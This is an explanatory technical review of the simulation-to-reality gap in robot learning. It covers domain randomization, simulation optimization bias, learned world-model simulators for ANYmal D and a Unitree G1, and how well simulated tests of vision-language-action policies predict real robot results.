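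In a press release from the Université libre de Bruxelles, Mauro Birattari, who led the research, gives the example of robots that have to travel back and forth between two areas. Evolution may produce robots that drive in a circle touching both areas, which does the job efficiently without steering by the surroundings. But the path depends on the exact size of the wheels. If a robot's wheels are 5 centimetres apart and the circle's radius is 50 centimetres, an outer wheel 1% too large shrinks the radius to about 45 centimetres, and the far side of the circle falls about 9 centimetres short.

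Birattari's team suggests using a less powerful design method. Their example, Chocolate, combines ready-made behaviours, such as moving towards light or stopping, with conditions for switching between them, instead of evolving a neural network. It can't produce the precise circle, so it scores lower in simulation, but it also has fewer ways to fit the simulator's peculiarities. According to the press release, the expected reduction in overfitting is a working hypothesis.

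By the selection inequality, a smaller set of policies contains fewer exploits, but the policy in it that performs best in reality may also be worse. A restricted method also does not exclude exploits that require no special skill. For example, sliding in Habitat raised the scores of agents trained without it, and would also help a ready-made behaviour that drives towards a light.

### Whether the gap grows as optimization continues

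In the earlier example of policies with simulator errors of 5 points, the gap between simulated and real success grows with the size of the search. The best of 10 policies has an average success rate of 71% in simulation and 65% in reality. The best of 10,000 has 87% in simulation and 74% in reality, so the larger search still finds a better robot policy despite the wider gap.

The result is different with a true exploit. Suppose again that ten policies in every thousand use a contact fault that raises their simulated success rate by 25 points. A search through ten policies will probably miss the fault and choose a policy that succeeds about 65% of the time on the robot. A search through a thousand will almost always choose a policy that uses the fault, and that policy also succeeds about 65% of the time on the robot. The larger search raises the simulated success rate from 71% to 96% without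 improving the real one.

Real performance can also fall as optimization continues. Swarm researchers call this overdesign, and *Complexity Measures*, a 2019 article on swarm design, reports that Birattari and colleagues traced it to the reality gap. In *The Influence of Robot Traits and Evolutionary Dynamics on the Reality Gap*, Van Diggelen, Ferrante and colleagues aimed to track the gap over the course of evolution. They evolved gaits for six robot bodies over 100 generations and tested the median controller from 31 runs on physical copies of the robots. They also looked for features of bodies and gaits that predict the gap. Based on the results, they ran a further experiment that excluded gaits that bounce a lot by giving a score of zero to any gait whose vertical speed exceeded 4 centimetres per second.

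Stopping training early or limiting the search can reduce the gap between simulated and real performance. But an engineer needs real trials to find out when to stop, because the simulated score keeps rising whether or not real performance improves.

### Simulation optimization bias

Muratore and colleagues looked for a stopping rule that needs no real trials. Their method addresses a weakness of domain randomization, which is that training can overfit to the limited number of random settings it uses.

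Suppose training uses n random settings, and let Ĵₙ(π) be a policy's average score over them. Let J_rand(π) be its average score over the whole randomized range. For any policy fixed in advance, Ĵₙ(π) is an unbiased estimate of J_rand(π). Training, however, looks for the policy with the highest Ĵₙ. That highest value is at least as large as the value for any particular policy π′:

max Ĵₙ(π) ≥ Ĵₙ(π′).

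Averaging both sides over the random draw of settings turns the right-hand side into J_rand(π′). The result holds for every π′, including the one that does best over the whole range, so

E[max Ĵₙ(π)] ≥ max J_rand(π).

By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function, such as a maximum, is at least the function of the average. The simulation optimization bias is the average of the maximum minus the maximum of the average. It is a form of the optimizer's curse in which the chance element is the random draw of simulator settings.

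On average, the bias never increases as the number of settings, n, grows. A policy's average score over n + 1 settings equals the mean of the n + 1 averages found by leaving out one setting at a time. On each smaller set, the policy can't outscore the best policy for that set, so its overall average can't exceed the average of those best scores.

The paper illustrates the bias with a person in a catapult who might be on Mars or Venus and wants the lowest possible flight. The person tunes the catapult's spring using 30 random draws of the planet. On average, the best result on those draws is about 0.9 metres lower than the lowest expected flight any spring setting can achieve.

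The stopping rule estimates how much a policy loses by having trained on one set of settings and not another:

1. Train a candidate policy on a random set of settings.
2. Draw several new sets. For each one, start from the candidate and train a reference policy on that set.
3. Run the candidate and each reference policy on the reference policy's own settings, with identical starting states and sensor noise. Record how far the reference policy is ahead.
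4. Calculate an upper confidence limit for the average lead. Stop if it is below a chosen threshold, and otherwise repeat the process with more settings.

The reference policies have an advantage because they trained on the settings used for the comparison, so on average the rule overestimates the candidate's loss. This error is useful because it makes the rule cautious. The main drawback is the amount of computation, since every round trains several policies and the robot will use at most one of them.

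Muratore and colleagues tried the method on a ball balancer, which tilts a plate with two motors to bring a ball to the centre, and a cart-pole, which moves a cart along a rail to keep a pole upright. Policies trained with one fixed set of parameters solved both tasks in simulation. On the real ball balancer, where each policy had 40 trials, they failed in all but two trials. On the real cart-pole they failed every time. Policies trained with randomization, by either the new method or an older one, usually worked on the real machines.

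The team suspected different causes for the remaining trouble on the two machines. For the ball balancer, they suspected that the fixed simulator had the wrong value for viscous friction, to which the policy trained in it was sensitive. Randomization is well suited to that kind of error. On the cart-pole, where every policy had a larger gap between simulation and reality, they suspected effects that the simulator left out, such as heavy wear on the plastic gear that drives the cart along its rail. Drawing more settings for the stopping rule couldn't have revealed the effect of that wear, because none of the simulated carts had a worn gear.

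The paper acknowledges that its estimate assumes the randomized range covers the real machine, and nobody can be sure that it does. The guarantee applies to new settings drawn from that same range.

### What new settings can and cannot reveal

The overestimate for a policy π̂ trained on n settings splits into two parts:

Ĵₙ(π̂) − J_real(π̂) = [Ĵₙ(π̂) − J_rand(π̂)] + [J_rand(π̂) − J_real(π̂)].

The first bracket is overfitting to the sampled settings. Testing on new settings measures it, and training on more settings reduces it. The second bracket is the error of the randomized simulator as a whole. Neither step changes this error unless it leads to a different policy.

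For example, a robot has to climb a 30-degree ramp and succeeds if its feet don't slip. With correctly modelled friction, this requires a friction coefficient of at least tan 30°, or 0.58. Real ramps have coefficients spread evenly between 0.5 and 0.8, and the simulator draws from the same range. About 74% of ramps, real or simulated, have enough friction.

The simulator also replaces the friction cone with a pyramid, the structural error described earlier. Seen from above, its friction limit is a square aligned with each foot, so the friction force along the square's diagonal can be √2 times, or 41%, too large. If the robot turns its feet out by 45 degrees, the diagonal points uphill, and the robot can climb the simulated ramp with a friction coefficient of only 0.41, lower than any in the range.

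Suppose training happens to draw five coefficients that are all above 0.58. Two gaits then have these success rates:

| Gait | Five training settings | New settings | Real ramps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feet straight | 100% | 74% | 74% |
| Feet turned out | 100% | 100% | 74% |

The new settings correct the score of the straight-footed gait but reproduce the false score of the turned-out gait, which now looks better. The randomized range includes every real coefficient, but the condition on ξ* still fails because every sampled simulator has the same square friction limit, so no coefficient reproduces real friction. With a wider range, from 0.3 to 0.8, the simulated success rates would be 45% for straight feet and 78% for turned-out feet, so the false advantage would remain.

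Jakobi's method could remove this advantage if the engineer knew about the square. The program could rotate the square relative to the foot by a random angle in each episode, so turning the feet out would no longer help reliably. The simulator would still provide about 12% too much grip on average, but no foot position would get more of it than another.

When a simulator's errors lie mainly in its parameters, tests on new settings can be quite informative. Swarm researchers call one such test pseudo-reality. *Iterative improvement in the automatic modular design of robot swarms*, a 2020 study, tested control software for 20 small robots in the simulator used to design it and again in the same simulator with different noise settings. The new settings changed the robots' performance. According to the study, earlier research had found that the size of the difference in performance indicates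 how reliably the software will work on real robots.

A policy that fails when the noise changes slightly will probably also struggle with the many small differences between the simulator and reality, so a large drop in performance is a good reason to reject it. The absence of a drop is weaker evidence in a policy's favour, since the turned-out gait would pass the same test.

### Better transfer and validation

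The claim that domain randomization produces policies that work better on real robots is easy to confuse with the claim that a high score in a randomized simulator shows that a particular policy will work. Valassakis, Ding and Johns (2020) provide evidence on both in *Crossing the Gap*, because they tested each policy in simulation with the same randomization it had trained with and then on a real robot arm.

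The arm had three tasks. It had to move its end to a point above a table, push a puck to a goal, and tilt a plate so that a puck slid to a goal. The real arm made 21 attempts with each policy at each of the first two tasks and seven at the third. The table gives the success rates of policies that saw only the current state:

| Training | Reaching: simulated / real | Pushing: simulated / real | Sliding: simulated / real |
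|---|---|---|---|
| No randomization | 100% / 19% | 100% / 19% | 100% / 0% |
| Randomized parameters | 99% / 62% | 55% / 33% | 40% / 0% |
| Random forces | 100% / 86% | 100% / 81% | 78% / 14% |

Randomizing the parameters more than tripled the real success rate at reaching and raised it at pushing. It also reduced how much the simulated scores overestimated real performance, from 81 points to 37 for reaching and to 22 for pushing. On the sliding task, it produced a cautious policy that never dropped the puck on the real arm but never brought it to the goal either. The policy trained without randomization dropped the puck every time.

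The best policies came from a simpler method, which kept the parameters fixed and pushed the simulated arm and objects with small random forces. Setting it up took hours, compared with days for randomizing the parameters, which numbered between 31 and 67 depending on the task. Random forces can stand in for errors that no parameter describes, since the policy has to recover from disturbances whatever their cause. But they average to zero, so they are a poor substitute for a consistent error such as too much grip in one direction. That may partly explain why even this method succeeded only once in seven attempts at sliding, the task that depends most on friction.

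These transfers relied on real-world data as well as simulation. The researchers set the ranges by comparing real and simulated movements, and allowed themselves up to two further adjustments after seeing how the trained policies did on the real arm.

The full set of policies provides evidence against treating the randomized score as validation. Valassakis and colleagues also trained policies that could use their recent history to adapt to the current settings. They tested eight policies on reaching, all trained with some form of randomization. One failed completely both in simulation and on the real arm. The other seven succeeded 97% to 100% of the time in simulation, but only 5% to 86% of the time on the real arm. With random forces, the policies with and without memory both scored 100% in simulation, but on the arm the policy without memory scored 86% and the one with memory scored 10%.

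The test was more useful for pushing. Among the seven randomized policies that the researchers judged safe to run on the arm, simulated and real success rates have a correlation of about 0.85. Without the one policy that did very well in both, the correlation falls to about 0.3.

Domain randomization has nonetheless produced impressive results on real robots. Valassakis and colleagues highlight OpenAI's robot hand, which learned to manipulate a cube and later a Rubik's cube. Muratore and colleagues list others, including opening a drawer and flying a drone by camera after training only on randomized artificial images. In each case, the evidence that the policy worked came from running it on the robot.

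Some teams now rely less on randomization. In *Too Much of a Good Thing*, Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues (2026) agree that randomization helped policies transfer in the past but write that too much of it makes policies overly cautious. They say teams have moved towards measuring the robot's properties and matching the simulator to them, although current training frameworks such as mjlab still apply random pushes.

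Their own robot is Apollo, a full-size humanoid made by Apptronik. They first train a walking policy in a simplified simulator without joint friction, delays or torque limits. They then train a second policy to imitate that motion in a more accurate simulator, which they have checked extensively against the hardware. The second policy runs on Apollo without further training. The team calls the accurate simulator a "validation sim", and the comparisons with Apollo justify the name better than any amount of randomization could. But the final policy also trains in that simulator, so training can still favour policies that exploit errors the comparisons missed.

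## Walking and grasping policies trained inside learned simulators

The learned simulators mentioned in the first section replace the physics engine with a neural network, usually trained on recordings of a robot. They can capture effects that textbook equations leave out, such as the behaviour of real motors. But their accuracy depends on what the recordings contain, and a policy in training can reach situations far from any the recordings cover.

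### A network in place of the physics engine

The Robotic World Model is a learned simulator for ANYmal D, a later version of the quadruped in the first section. *Offline Robotic World Model* (Li, Krause and Hutter, 2025) uses it to train walking policies from recorded data alone. The simulator represents the robot's state by 45 numbers: the velocity and rotation of the body, the direction of gravity, and the angle, speed and torque of each of the twelve joints. Fifty times per simulated second, a network takes the last 32 states and joint commands and predicts how the state will change by the next step. A second network predicts which feet are touching the ground and whether the episode has ended in a fall.

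Neither network computes contact forces. If the predicted feet push on the ground and never pull, it is only because the recorded feet did. To train a policy, the program starts thousands of simulated robots from recorded states, lets the policy choose their commands, and feeds each predicted state back in as input for the next prediction. Researchers call such a run an imagined rollout, and they call a policy's return in the learned simulator its imagined return.

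Feeding predictions back in makes errors build up. Suppose each prediction adds a new error of size ε, and the network multiplies any existing error by a factor L at each step. After n steps the total error is

ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹).

If L is above 1, old errors grow. If it is below 1, they die away.

L depends on how the network is trained. Joyjeet Singh, an independent researcher, rebuilt the Robotic World Model from its released code and ten recorded episodes, and measured L in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*. In networks trained to predict one step ahead from true recorded states, L was about 1.012. Training on eight-step rollouts, as Li and colleagues do, also exposes the network to its own errors, and it lowered L to about 0.991.

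Each policy update uses rollouts of 100 steps, or two seconds, over which the sum is about 195ε with one-step training and 67ε with eight-step training. One-step training also made ε about 14% smaller, so the formula predicts about 2.5 times as much error after two seconds as with eight-step training. Singh measured 2.6 times as much, so comparing the networks only one step ahead would have favored the one with more error by then.

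In *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty*, Zymla, Thiele and Pitz (2026) compared four ways of training a network on about six million recorded steps of a simulated ANYmal D. They saw a similar reversal over longer predictions. The network with the smallest error over 32 steps had the largest error over 160.

Missing data cause a different problem. A physics engine applies the same equations whether the robot trots or falls, but a network trained on recordings without falls has to extrapolate when the robot tips over, and nothing in its training limits its error there. The safe horizon described earlier depends on the largest one-step error anywhere, so it guarantees almost nothing for a learned simulator with such a gap.

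### An early example from a computer game

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, trained an agent inside a learned copy of a scene from the computer game Doom. Monsters shoot fireballs from across a room, and the score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. The network learned the game from 10,000 recorded episodes of random play. A setting called the temperature controlled how random its predictions were. Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent at each of five temperatures and then ran it in the actual game:

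| Temperature | Score in the learned game | Score in the actual game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play scores 210 in the actual game, so the agent with the best score in the learned game had learned nothing useful. At a temperature of 0.10, the monsters in the learned game never fired, whatever the agent did, so that simulator was too easy for every policy. In other early experiments, the agent did find an exploit, a way of moving that made fireballs vanish as they formed.

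Higher temperatures made such tricks unreliable, much as Jakobi's randomization did. But the best temperature, 1.15, ranked fourth out of five by score in the learned game, so Ha and Schmidhuber needed the actual game to find it.

### Ensembles and uncertainty penalties

If a learned simulator is least reliable where data are missing, one defence is to keep the policy away from those regions. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) surveys the methods in use, including short rollouts, cautious training objectives and a steady supply of new real data. Many methods also need an estimate of where the simulator is unreliable. This usually comes from an ensemble, a set of networks trained on the same task with different samples of the data. Their predictions tend to match where the data determine the answer and differ elsewhere.

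Li and colleagues gave the Robotic World Model five output heads, each of which makes its own prediction, and subtracted their disagreement from the reward:

penalized reward = r − λu.

Here r is the ordinary reward, u measures how far the five predictions differ, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ at 0.5 or below, policies earned high imagined rewards, but many failed to walk when the team tested them outside the learned simulator. With λ at 2 or above, the policies were too cautious. A value in between worked, and Li and colleagues report that a policy trained by their method ran successfully on the real robot. The team could not have chosen the right λ from imagined reward alone, because policies trained with too small a penalty also scored well.

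Zymla and colleagues also found, in simulation, that the penalty narrows the gap between imagined and simulated return for ANYmal D. A narrow gap doesn't mean the policy is good, because a robot that stands still is also easy to predict.

Singh found that the disagreement ranked errors well but underestimated their size. After 100 steps, its rank correlation with the network's actual error was 0.90. If the disagreement were an accurate standard deviation, about 68% of outcomes would fall within one unit of it, but only 4.6% did. Reaching 68% would require multiplying it by 6.6 one step ahead and by 31 after 100 steps. A larger λ could make up for a constant shortfall, but no single λ can correct one that grows along the rollout.

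The design explains much of this. The five heads share 89% of their parameters, so they tend to make the same errors, and an error they all make produces no disagreement and no penalty. The program also feeds the average of the five predictions back to every head, so even at step 100 they all start from the same predicted state and their disagreement reflects only the latest step. When Singh let each head continue from its own predictions, the figure rose from 4.6% to 33%.

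Each head also predicts its own variance σ², which should capture randomness in the robot's motion. But the average training loss for a prediction μ of a true value y is

(μ − y)² + σ²,

which is smallest when σ is zero, however random the robot is. In the released network, σ was more than a thousand times smaller than the actual error. Li and colleagues took the low values as a sign that the robot's motion has little randomness. The penalty doesn't use σ, so this fault did not affect the policies directly.

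These measurements may even flatter the released network, because it may have trained on the same ten episodes.

### Policies that walked only in imagination

Singh then used the original training code to train walking policies inside several simulators. These included the network Li and colleagues had released and three rebuilt versions that had learned from the ten recorded episodes and predicted held-out recordings well. To test the policies, Singh built a model of ANYmal D by hand in the MuJoCo physics engine. The policy Li and colleagues had released fell in only 1 of 80 episodes there, which is some evidence that the MuJoCo model is a fair test.

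The policy trained in the released simulator had an imagined return of 2.07 and fell in 10% of its physics episodes. The policies trained in the rebuilt simulators had imagined returns of 5.13, 3.95 and 3.79 and fell in every episode.

The returns are hard to compare because each comes from a different simulator. The rebuilt simulators had a single output head and therefore no uncertainty penalty, which may explain part of their higher returns. The 10% fall rate is also favourable, since two later policies trained in the released simulator fell about a third of the time. Still, the difference in falls is large, and an engineer choosing by imagined return would have picked a policy that always fell.

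The recordings help explain the failures because they contain 200 seconds of trotting, stored as 10,000 rows of data, and no falls. The network that predicts the end of an episode therefore had no falls to learn from. In the rebuilt simulators, a robot that should have fallen could keep collecting reward.

In these simulators, at most one of 512 episodes ended in a fall. Those runs amount to a fresh-seed test, which all three policies would have passed. Even when Singh gave the simulators the true history leading up to a fall in the physics engine, they predicted the fall within 0.2 seconds in at most 12% of cases.

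Missed falls can't be the whole explanation, because the released simulator also missed all eight such falls by its own policy, yet that policy usually stayed upright. The failed policies' imagined states and commands were also much further from the training data. Their distance was 6.6 to 7.9 times that of Li and colleagues' policy, compared with 1.9 times for the policy trained in the released simulator. Only about 13% of the velocity commands used in training were close to any in the recordings, so the rebuilt simulators had little data on the rest.

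Adding five heads and the penalty did not solve the problem. Singh trained two policies in a five-headed simulator built from the same recordings. One stood still and the other fell in every episode.

More data did not solve the problem either. Singh generated six million steps in the MuJoCo model, including clumsy and random movement, and trained new simulators on them. One of these simulators predicted held-out physics data better than the released simulator at 1, 8 and 100 steps. But when Singh ran Li and colleagues' policy inside it, the policy fell in 39% of episodes, though it almost never falls in MuJoCo.

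In a simulator trained for half as long on the same data, a new policy learned to end its imagined episodes after a single step. The heads disagreed so much that the penalty outweighed any reward the policy could get by walking. The penalty was meant to guard against a wrong world, but it gave the policy a wrong reward. Singh traces part of this failure to poor scaling of the data and far too little training, so it is weak evidence about what a well-trained simulator with this much data could do.

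### More accurate simulators and worse policies

Only the released simulator and two lightly compressed copies of it had produced walking policies. Singh next fine-tuned the released simulator in small steps, continuing its training on new data from the MuJoCo robot, to find out when policies trained in it would stop walking. The 18 resulting copies differed in the amount of fine-tuning, the learning rate and the data.

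Singh trained two policies in each copy, and a third when the first two policies' results disagreed. Each policy received a walking score from 0 to 1 for how closely the robot followed its commanded velocity, with every step after a fall counting as zero. Li and colleagues' policy scored 0.94, standing still scored 0.07, and the two policies trained in the unmodified simulator scored about 0.6. A copy failed if at least two of its policies scored below 0.15.

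All 18 copies predicted held-out physics data better than the original, both one step and eight steps ahead, but 13 of them failed. At the original learning rate, 20 fine-tuning steps were enough to make every copy fail, and at a tenth of that rate, 160 steps were enough. The three copies with the smallest eight-step error all failed, with an average walking score of about 0.06.

The held-out data came from a good policy walking normally. A policy in training starts out clumsy and tries many other movements, so the simulator's accuracy on normal walking is only weak evidence that it predicts those movements well.

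A different check did much better. Singh ran Li and colleagues' policy, which walks well in the physics engine, inside each of the 19 simulators. The checks had these rank correlations with the walking scores of the policies trained there:

| Check on the simulator | Rank correlation with walking scores |
|---|---|
| Small error eight steps ahead | about −0.4 |
| Small error 100 steps ahead | +0.16 |
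| Trusted policy follows its commands well | +0.79 |
| Heads disagree little while the trusted policy walks | +0.84 |

This check uses information from outside the simulator. The tester already knows that the policy can walk, so if it stumbles in the simulator, the simulator is wrong. But a team working on its first robot may have no such policy, and the check covers only the movements that the trusted policy makes.

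All 19 simulators were fine-tuned from the same network, and the check may rank them well only because it measures how far each one had moved from the original. Singh had planned it as a secondary test, and the main planned comparisons between checks were inconclusive. With so few simulators, the uncertainty is wide. For the error 100 steps ahead, the 95% interval runs from −0.34 to +0.65.

Singh doesn't know why the more accurate copies produced worse policies. Fine-tuning may have made the heads disagree more, which would have raised the penalty for walking. If so, some of the policies failed because their reward had changed, not because they exploited the simulator.

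The audit covers one robot with one gait on flat ground, and Singh tested nothing on hardware. The hand-built physics model is also imperfect. When Singh replayed recorded commands in it, the simulated motion after two seconds was further from the recording than a forecast of no change. A policy that falls in this model could do better or worse on a real ANYmal.

### A box that jumped into the robot's hand

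Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026) used real robots in *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*. In one task, a Unitree G1 humanoid had to grasp a box by its flexible handle and lift it off a table. Their learned simulator had 1.4 billion parameters and predicted the robot's camera images ten times a second. They first trained it on 16.5 hours of unstructured play on the real robot.

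Policies trained in this simulator learned to get the box without grasping it. In one rollout, the hand moved into a lifting pose and the box jumped into its grip. In another, the hand stayed well away and the box slid towards it, as if pulled by what the researchers call an "invisible force". The box probably jumped because a hand in that pose was usually holding a box in the recordings, so the network had learned to predict the two together.

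The team then ran the exploiting policies on the real G1 and recorded the results. This finds the missing data efficiently because the policies lead the robot into the situations that the simulator gets wrong. Each attempt gave the network an example of a hand in the lifting pose with the box still on the table. The team fine-tuned the simulator on the play data and all the new recordings, and repeated the process for seven rounds, which added 4.4 hours of data. In their before-and-after comparison, the box stopped jumping and sliding.

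A policy trained in the corrected simulator by the team's own method lifted the real box in 8 of 10 attempts, and a policy trained to imitate human demonstrations, without a simulator, succeeded in 7. The first result is good evidence that the simulator-trained policy works, though ten attempts are too few to narrow its true success rate beyond a range of about 44% to 97%.

The size of the simulator also mattered. For comparison, the team trained policies inside a much smaller network that the method otherwise uses only to compute gradients. Those policies failed all 30 real attempts across three tasks. On the G1 task, the small network's predictions were less accurate and varied much less relative to their errors. The researchers describe the network as "confidently wrong", and an uncertainty penalty based on the variation in its predictions would have given little warning.

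### Does correction end exploitation or move it?

The selection inequality implies that after each correction, training again selects for whatever errors remain. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that some value inversions will also survive any correction that doesn't make the simulator rank all policies as reality does. The need for repeated rounds of correction on the G1 is consistent with these results.

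In practice, the size of the remaining faults matters most. If a round of correction replaces a jumping box with a slightly wrong grip strength, the next policy may still work. The success rate of 8 in 10 suggests that the remaining errors were tolerable for that policy. New data per round rose from 0.19 hours to 1.00 and then fell to 0.43, but those hours reflect the team's effort as much as the number of exploits left. The gap between simulated and real success after each round would be a better measure of the remaining faults.

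One policy's success also doesn't show that the simulator is reliable for training others. When Amigo and colleagues used proximal policy optimization to train a policy in the same simulator, it lifted the real box only once in 10 attempts. The policy may have relied on remaining faults in the simulator, or it may have learned less, since it also earned less reward there.

The method suits grasping better than walking. A robot that closes its hand on nothing is usually unharmed, but a walking policy that exploits a simulator's failure to predict falls will make a real quadruped fall over. Fine-tuning can also make a simulator worse for training, as it did for 13 of Singh's 18 copies, so the policies trained in each corrected simulator must be tested again.

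*RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) proposes a repair that needs no new robot data. A person picks the more physically realistic of two imagined sequences, and fine-tuning makes the network assign that sequence a higher probability. The person has to judge realism because, if asked which sequence was better at the task, they might pick one in which a maze-running agent arrived sooner by passing through a wall.

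Their method directs the comparisons to places where members of an ensemble disagree. In 10-by-10 mazes, 1,600 comparisons raised the share of correctly predicted moves from 87.6% to 97.2%. A program that knew the true maze made these comparisons in place of human judges. The remaining errors could include a wall that an agent can walk through, and human judges would miss faults that look normal on video.

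### Short horizons and frequent replanning

Some systems that optimize against a learned model show little sign of exploiting it. Spieler and Behnke (2026), in *Dream-MPC*, studied an agent that replans at every step. The agent observes the actual state, uses the learned model to improve five candidate action sequences, and takes the first action of the best one. They checked for exploitation in a version that planned 15 steps ahead.

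Spieler and Behnke compared the model's predicted returns with the agent's actual returns on Acrobot, the swinging two-link arm from the first section. The differences were small over three training runs with ten test episodes each. They think this is probably because of the short horizon, and that replanning may also help compensate for the model's mistakes.

Both explanations fit the formula for accumulated error. A model error has at most 15 steps to grow before a new observation replaces the prediction. A policy trained in the Robotic World Model also observes the robot's true state once deployed, but it learned its responses in 100-step rollouts without such corrections. The Acrobot agent also kept adding its own experience to the model's training data, so if it moved into a badly modelled situation, the model soon had data from there.

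The result comes from one simulated task and was not tested on a robot. The agent also averaged only 147 of a possible 1,000 points, so it may not have optimized hard enough to expose the model's faults. Spieler and Behnke acknowledge that their models of other tasks may be less accurate.

Their other experiments suggest limits to both defences. Planning further ahead, or spending more computation on each plan, lowered performance on some tasks, possibly because the model was inaccurate over longer horizons. They also tried an uncertainty penalty based on disagreement between several estimates of future reward. On a simulated running dog, high disagreement was a good predictor of a poor episode. But adding the penalty to TD-MPC2, an existing planning method, lowered its average score on all three groups of tasks.

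## Policies trained on real data and tested in simulation

Most of the policies in the previous sections learned in a simulator, so training could teach them to exploit any simulator error that raised their scores. Many robot arms now run on vision-language-action policies, large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers train them mostly to imitate recordings of people operating real robots. Real trials are slow, so developers often test the finished policy in simulation. The simulator still has errors, but training on real recordings does not teach the policy to exploit them.

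### Why the test is fairer

The simulated score is still the real score plus the simulator error, e(π). Reinforcement learning in the simulator trains a policy to increase that sum. Imitation learning instead trains it to match the recorded actions, and the simulator's errors don't affect how well it matches them. The selection inequality doesn't apply either, because it concerns a policy chosen for having the highest simulated score.

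The error can still be large, and it often makes the simulated score too low. A network trained only on real camera images may perform poorly on rendered ones, and a grasp that worked in the recordings may slip in the simulated physics.

When a policy is trained on real data and tested in simulation, a high score is good evidence of skill, because a clumsy policy is unlikely to succeed by luck in a simulator it has never seen. A low score is weaker evidence of poor skill, because errors in the simulator may have caused the failure. For a policy trained in the simulator, a low score is more informative than a high one, which could come from either skill or an exploit.

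### One policy in two booths

X Square Robot's *X2Real Technical Report* (2026) describes a direct test. The company built simulated copies of eight tasks that a two-armed robot performs inside a real green booth, and tuned the simulated arms until they followed recorded movements closely. It then trained a policy called wall-oss-0.5 on real demonstrations of the tasks, with no simulated data at any stage of training, and ran it in both the real booth and the simulated one.

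On five general tasks, such as sorting blocks by colour and pressing buttons in order, the correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.96. Adding three tasks that needed more precision, such as sliding a ring onto a rod, lowered the correlation to 0.74. A progress score that gives credit for completed stages correlated more strongly, at 0.99 on the five tasks and 0.84 on all eight.

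These correlations are across tasks for one policy, whereas Kadian and colleagues' sim-vs-real correlation is across different agents. They indicate that the simulator predicts which tasks are hard for this policy, but not that it predicts which of two policies is better. They are also imprecise because they are based on few tasks. With five tasks, the usual 95% confidence interval for the 0.96 correlation starts at about 0.5, and with eight tasks, the interval for the 0.74 correlation runs from 0.07 to 0.95.

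In one of the general tasks, the robot has to move a bowl to the centre of the table and put a spoon in it. It succeeded 100% of the time in reality and 80% in simulation. The real robot picked up the spoon on the first try, but the simulated one needed about ten tries in nearly every episode. If each simulated grasp worked one time in ten, a robot with time for 15 attempts would succeed in 79% of episodes, so the success rate can be high even when the simulated physics of grasping is very wrong.

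The policy succeeded in putting a pair of glasses on a shelf 70% of the time in reality but never in simulation. When it misplaced the simulated glasses, their legs could fold, and it had not learned to handle folded glasses. X Square Robot suspects that the simulator's physics, the controller or the rendered images caused the problem. Roughly the same problem may have lowered the success rate by 20 percentage points on the spoon task, where the robot could try again, and by 70 on the glasses task, where it usually couldn't.

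### Comparing several policies

Developers usually want to know which of several policies is best. A rank correlation measures how well a simulator preserves their order, but it treats all swaps of neighbouring policies alike. Suppose three policies succeed 80%, 75% and 40% of the time on the real robot. A simulator that swaps the first two and one that swaps the last two both have a rank correlation of 0.5, although the second mistake is far more serious.

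The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) takes the size of the mistake into account. For each policy i, it finds the largest real difference from any policy j that the simulator puts on the wrong side of it, and then averages over the N policies:

MMRV = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| · Vᵢⱼ.

Here Rᵢ is policy i's real success rate, and Vᵢⱼ is 1 if the simulator orders the pair wrongly and 0 otherwise. Swapping the first two policies in the example gives (0.05 + 0.05 + 0)/3, or 0.03. Swapping the last two gives 0.23. Each wrongly ordered pair is a value inversion, so an MMRV of zero means the policies tested have none. Like a correlation, MMRV is unaffected by any error that all the policies share.

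Some simulators do very well on these measures. *SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong et al., 2026) built simulated scenes from videos of real ones and tested five types of policy on seven tasks, without first adapting the policies to the simulator. The mean correlation between simulated and real results was 0.911, and the MMRV was 0.018. An earlier simulator's correlation was more than 0.59 lower in the same comparison.

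*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three existing simulated benchmarks, using five vision-language-action policies and nine tabletop tasks. The researchers varied the scene's appearance, the layout, the wording of the instruction and the objects, and ran 11,800 simulated and 1,115 real trials. They also took the best of the three, REALM, and gave the policies a little extra training in it. The table shows averages over the kinds of variation:

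| Simulated benchmark | Rank correlation | MMRV |
|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER | 0.400 | 0.128 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.575 | 0.060 |
| REALM | 0.700 | 0.030 |
| REALM, after extra training in it | 0.875 | 0.015 |

A simulator can predict how policies will rank on a real robot under one kind of variation but not under another. VLA-Arena ranked the five policies in the same order as the real-robot tests when the researchers reworded the instructions, but the rank correlation between the two was zero when they changed the lighting and image quality.

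The real success rates are noisy because each comes from about 45 trials, which gives a standard error of up to 7 percentage points. With only five policies, a random ordering also has a rank correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. The gap between SIMPLER and REALM is therefore more convincing than the smaller differences.

### Contact faults that throw objects away

RoboTwin 2.0 is a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots, and five of its tasks involve placing objects in thin-walled containers. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, audited the LingBot-VA policy on these tasks. The policy failed in 44 of 260 episodes, and in 40 of those a physics artifact threw the placed object. The physics engine had wrongly detected an overlap of about 2 centimetres between the object and the container wall, and corrected the overlap within a single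 time step. In one case, a can accelerated from 0.2 to 22 metres per second with no part of the robot touching it.

The engine did not cause all 40 failures. When Zhou and colleagues replayed the same commands and limited the speed of the ejection, 21 of the 40 became successes. Another 19 episodes had succeeded despite an artifact (a can that flies out of a basket sometimes lands back in it), and 10 of those failed in the replay. Overall, the success rate rose from 83.1% to 87.3%.

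A replay repeats fixed commands, so it can't show how the policy would have reacted to a can that stayed put. Zhou and colleagues therefore also repaired the engine and ran new episodes. LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100, compared with 89 of 100 in the original engine.

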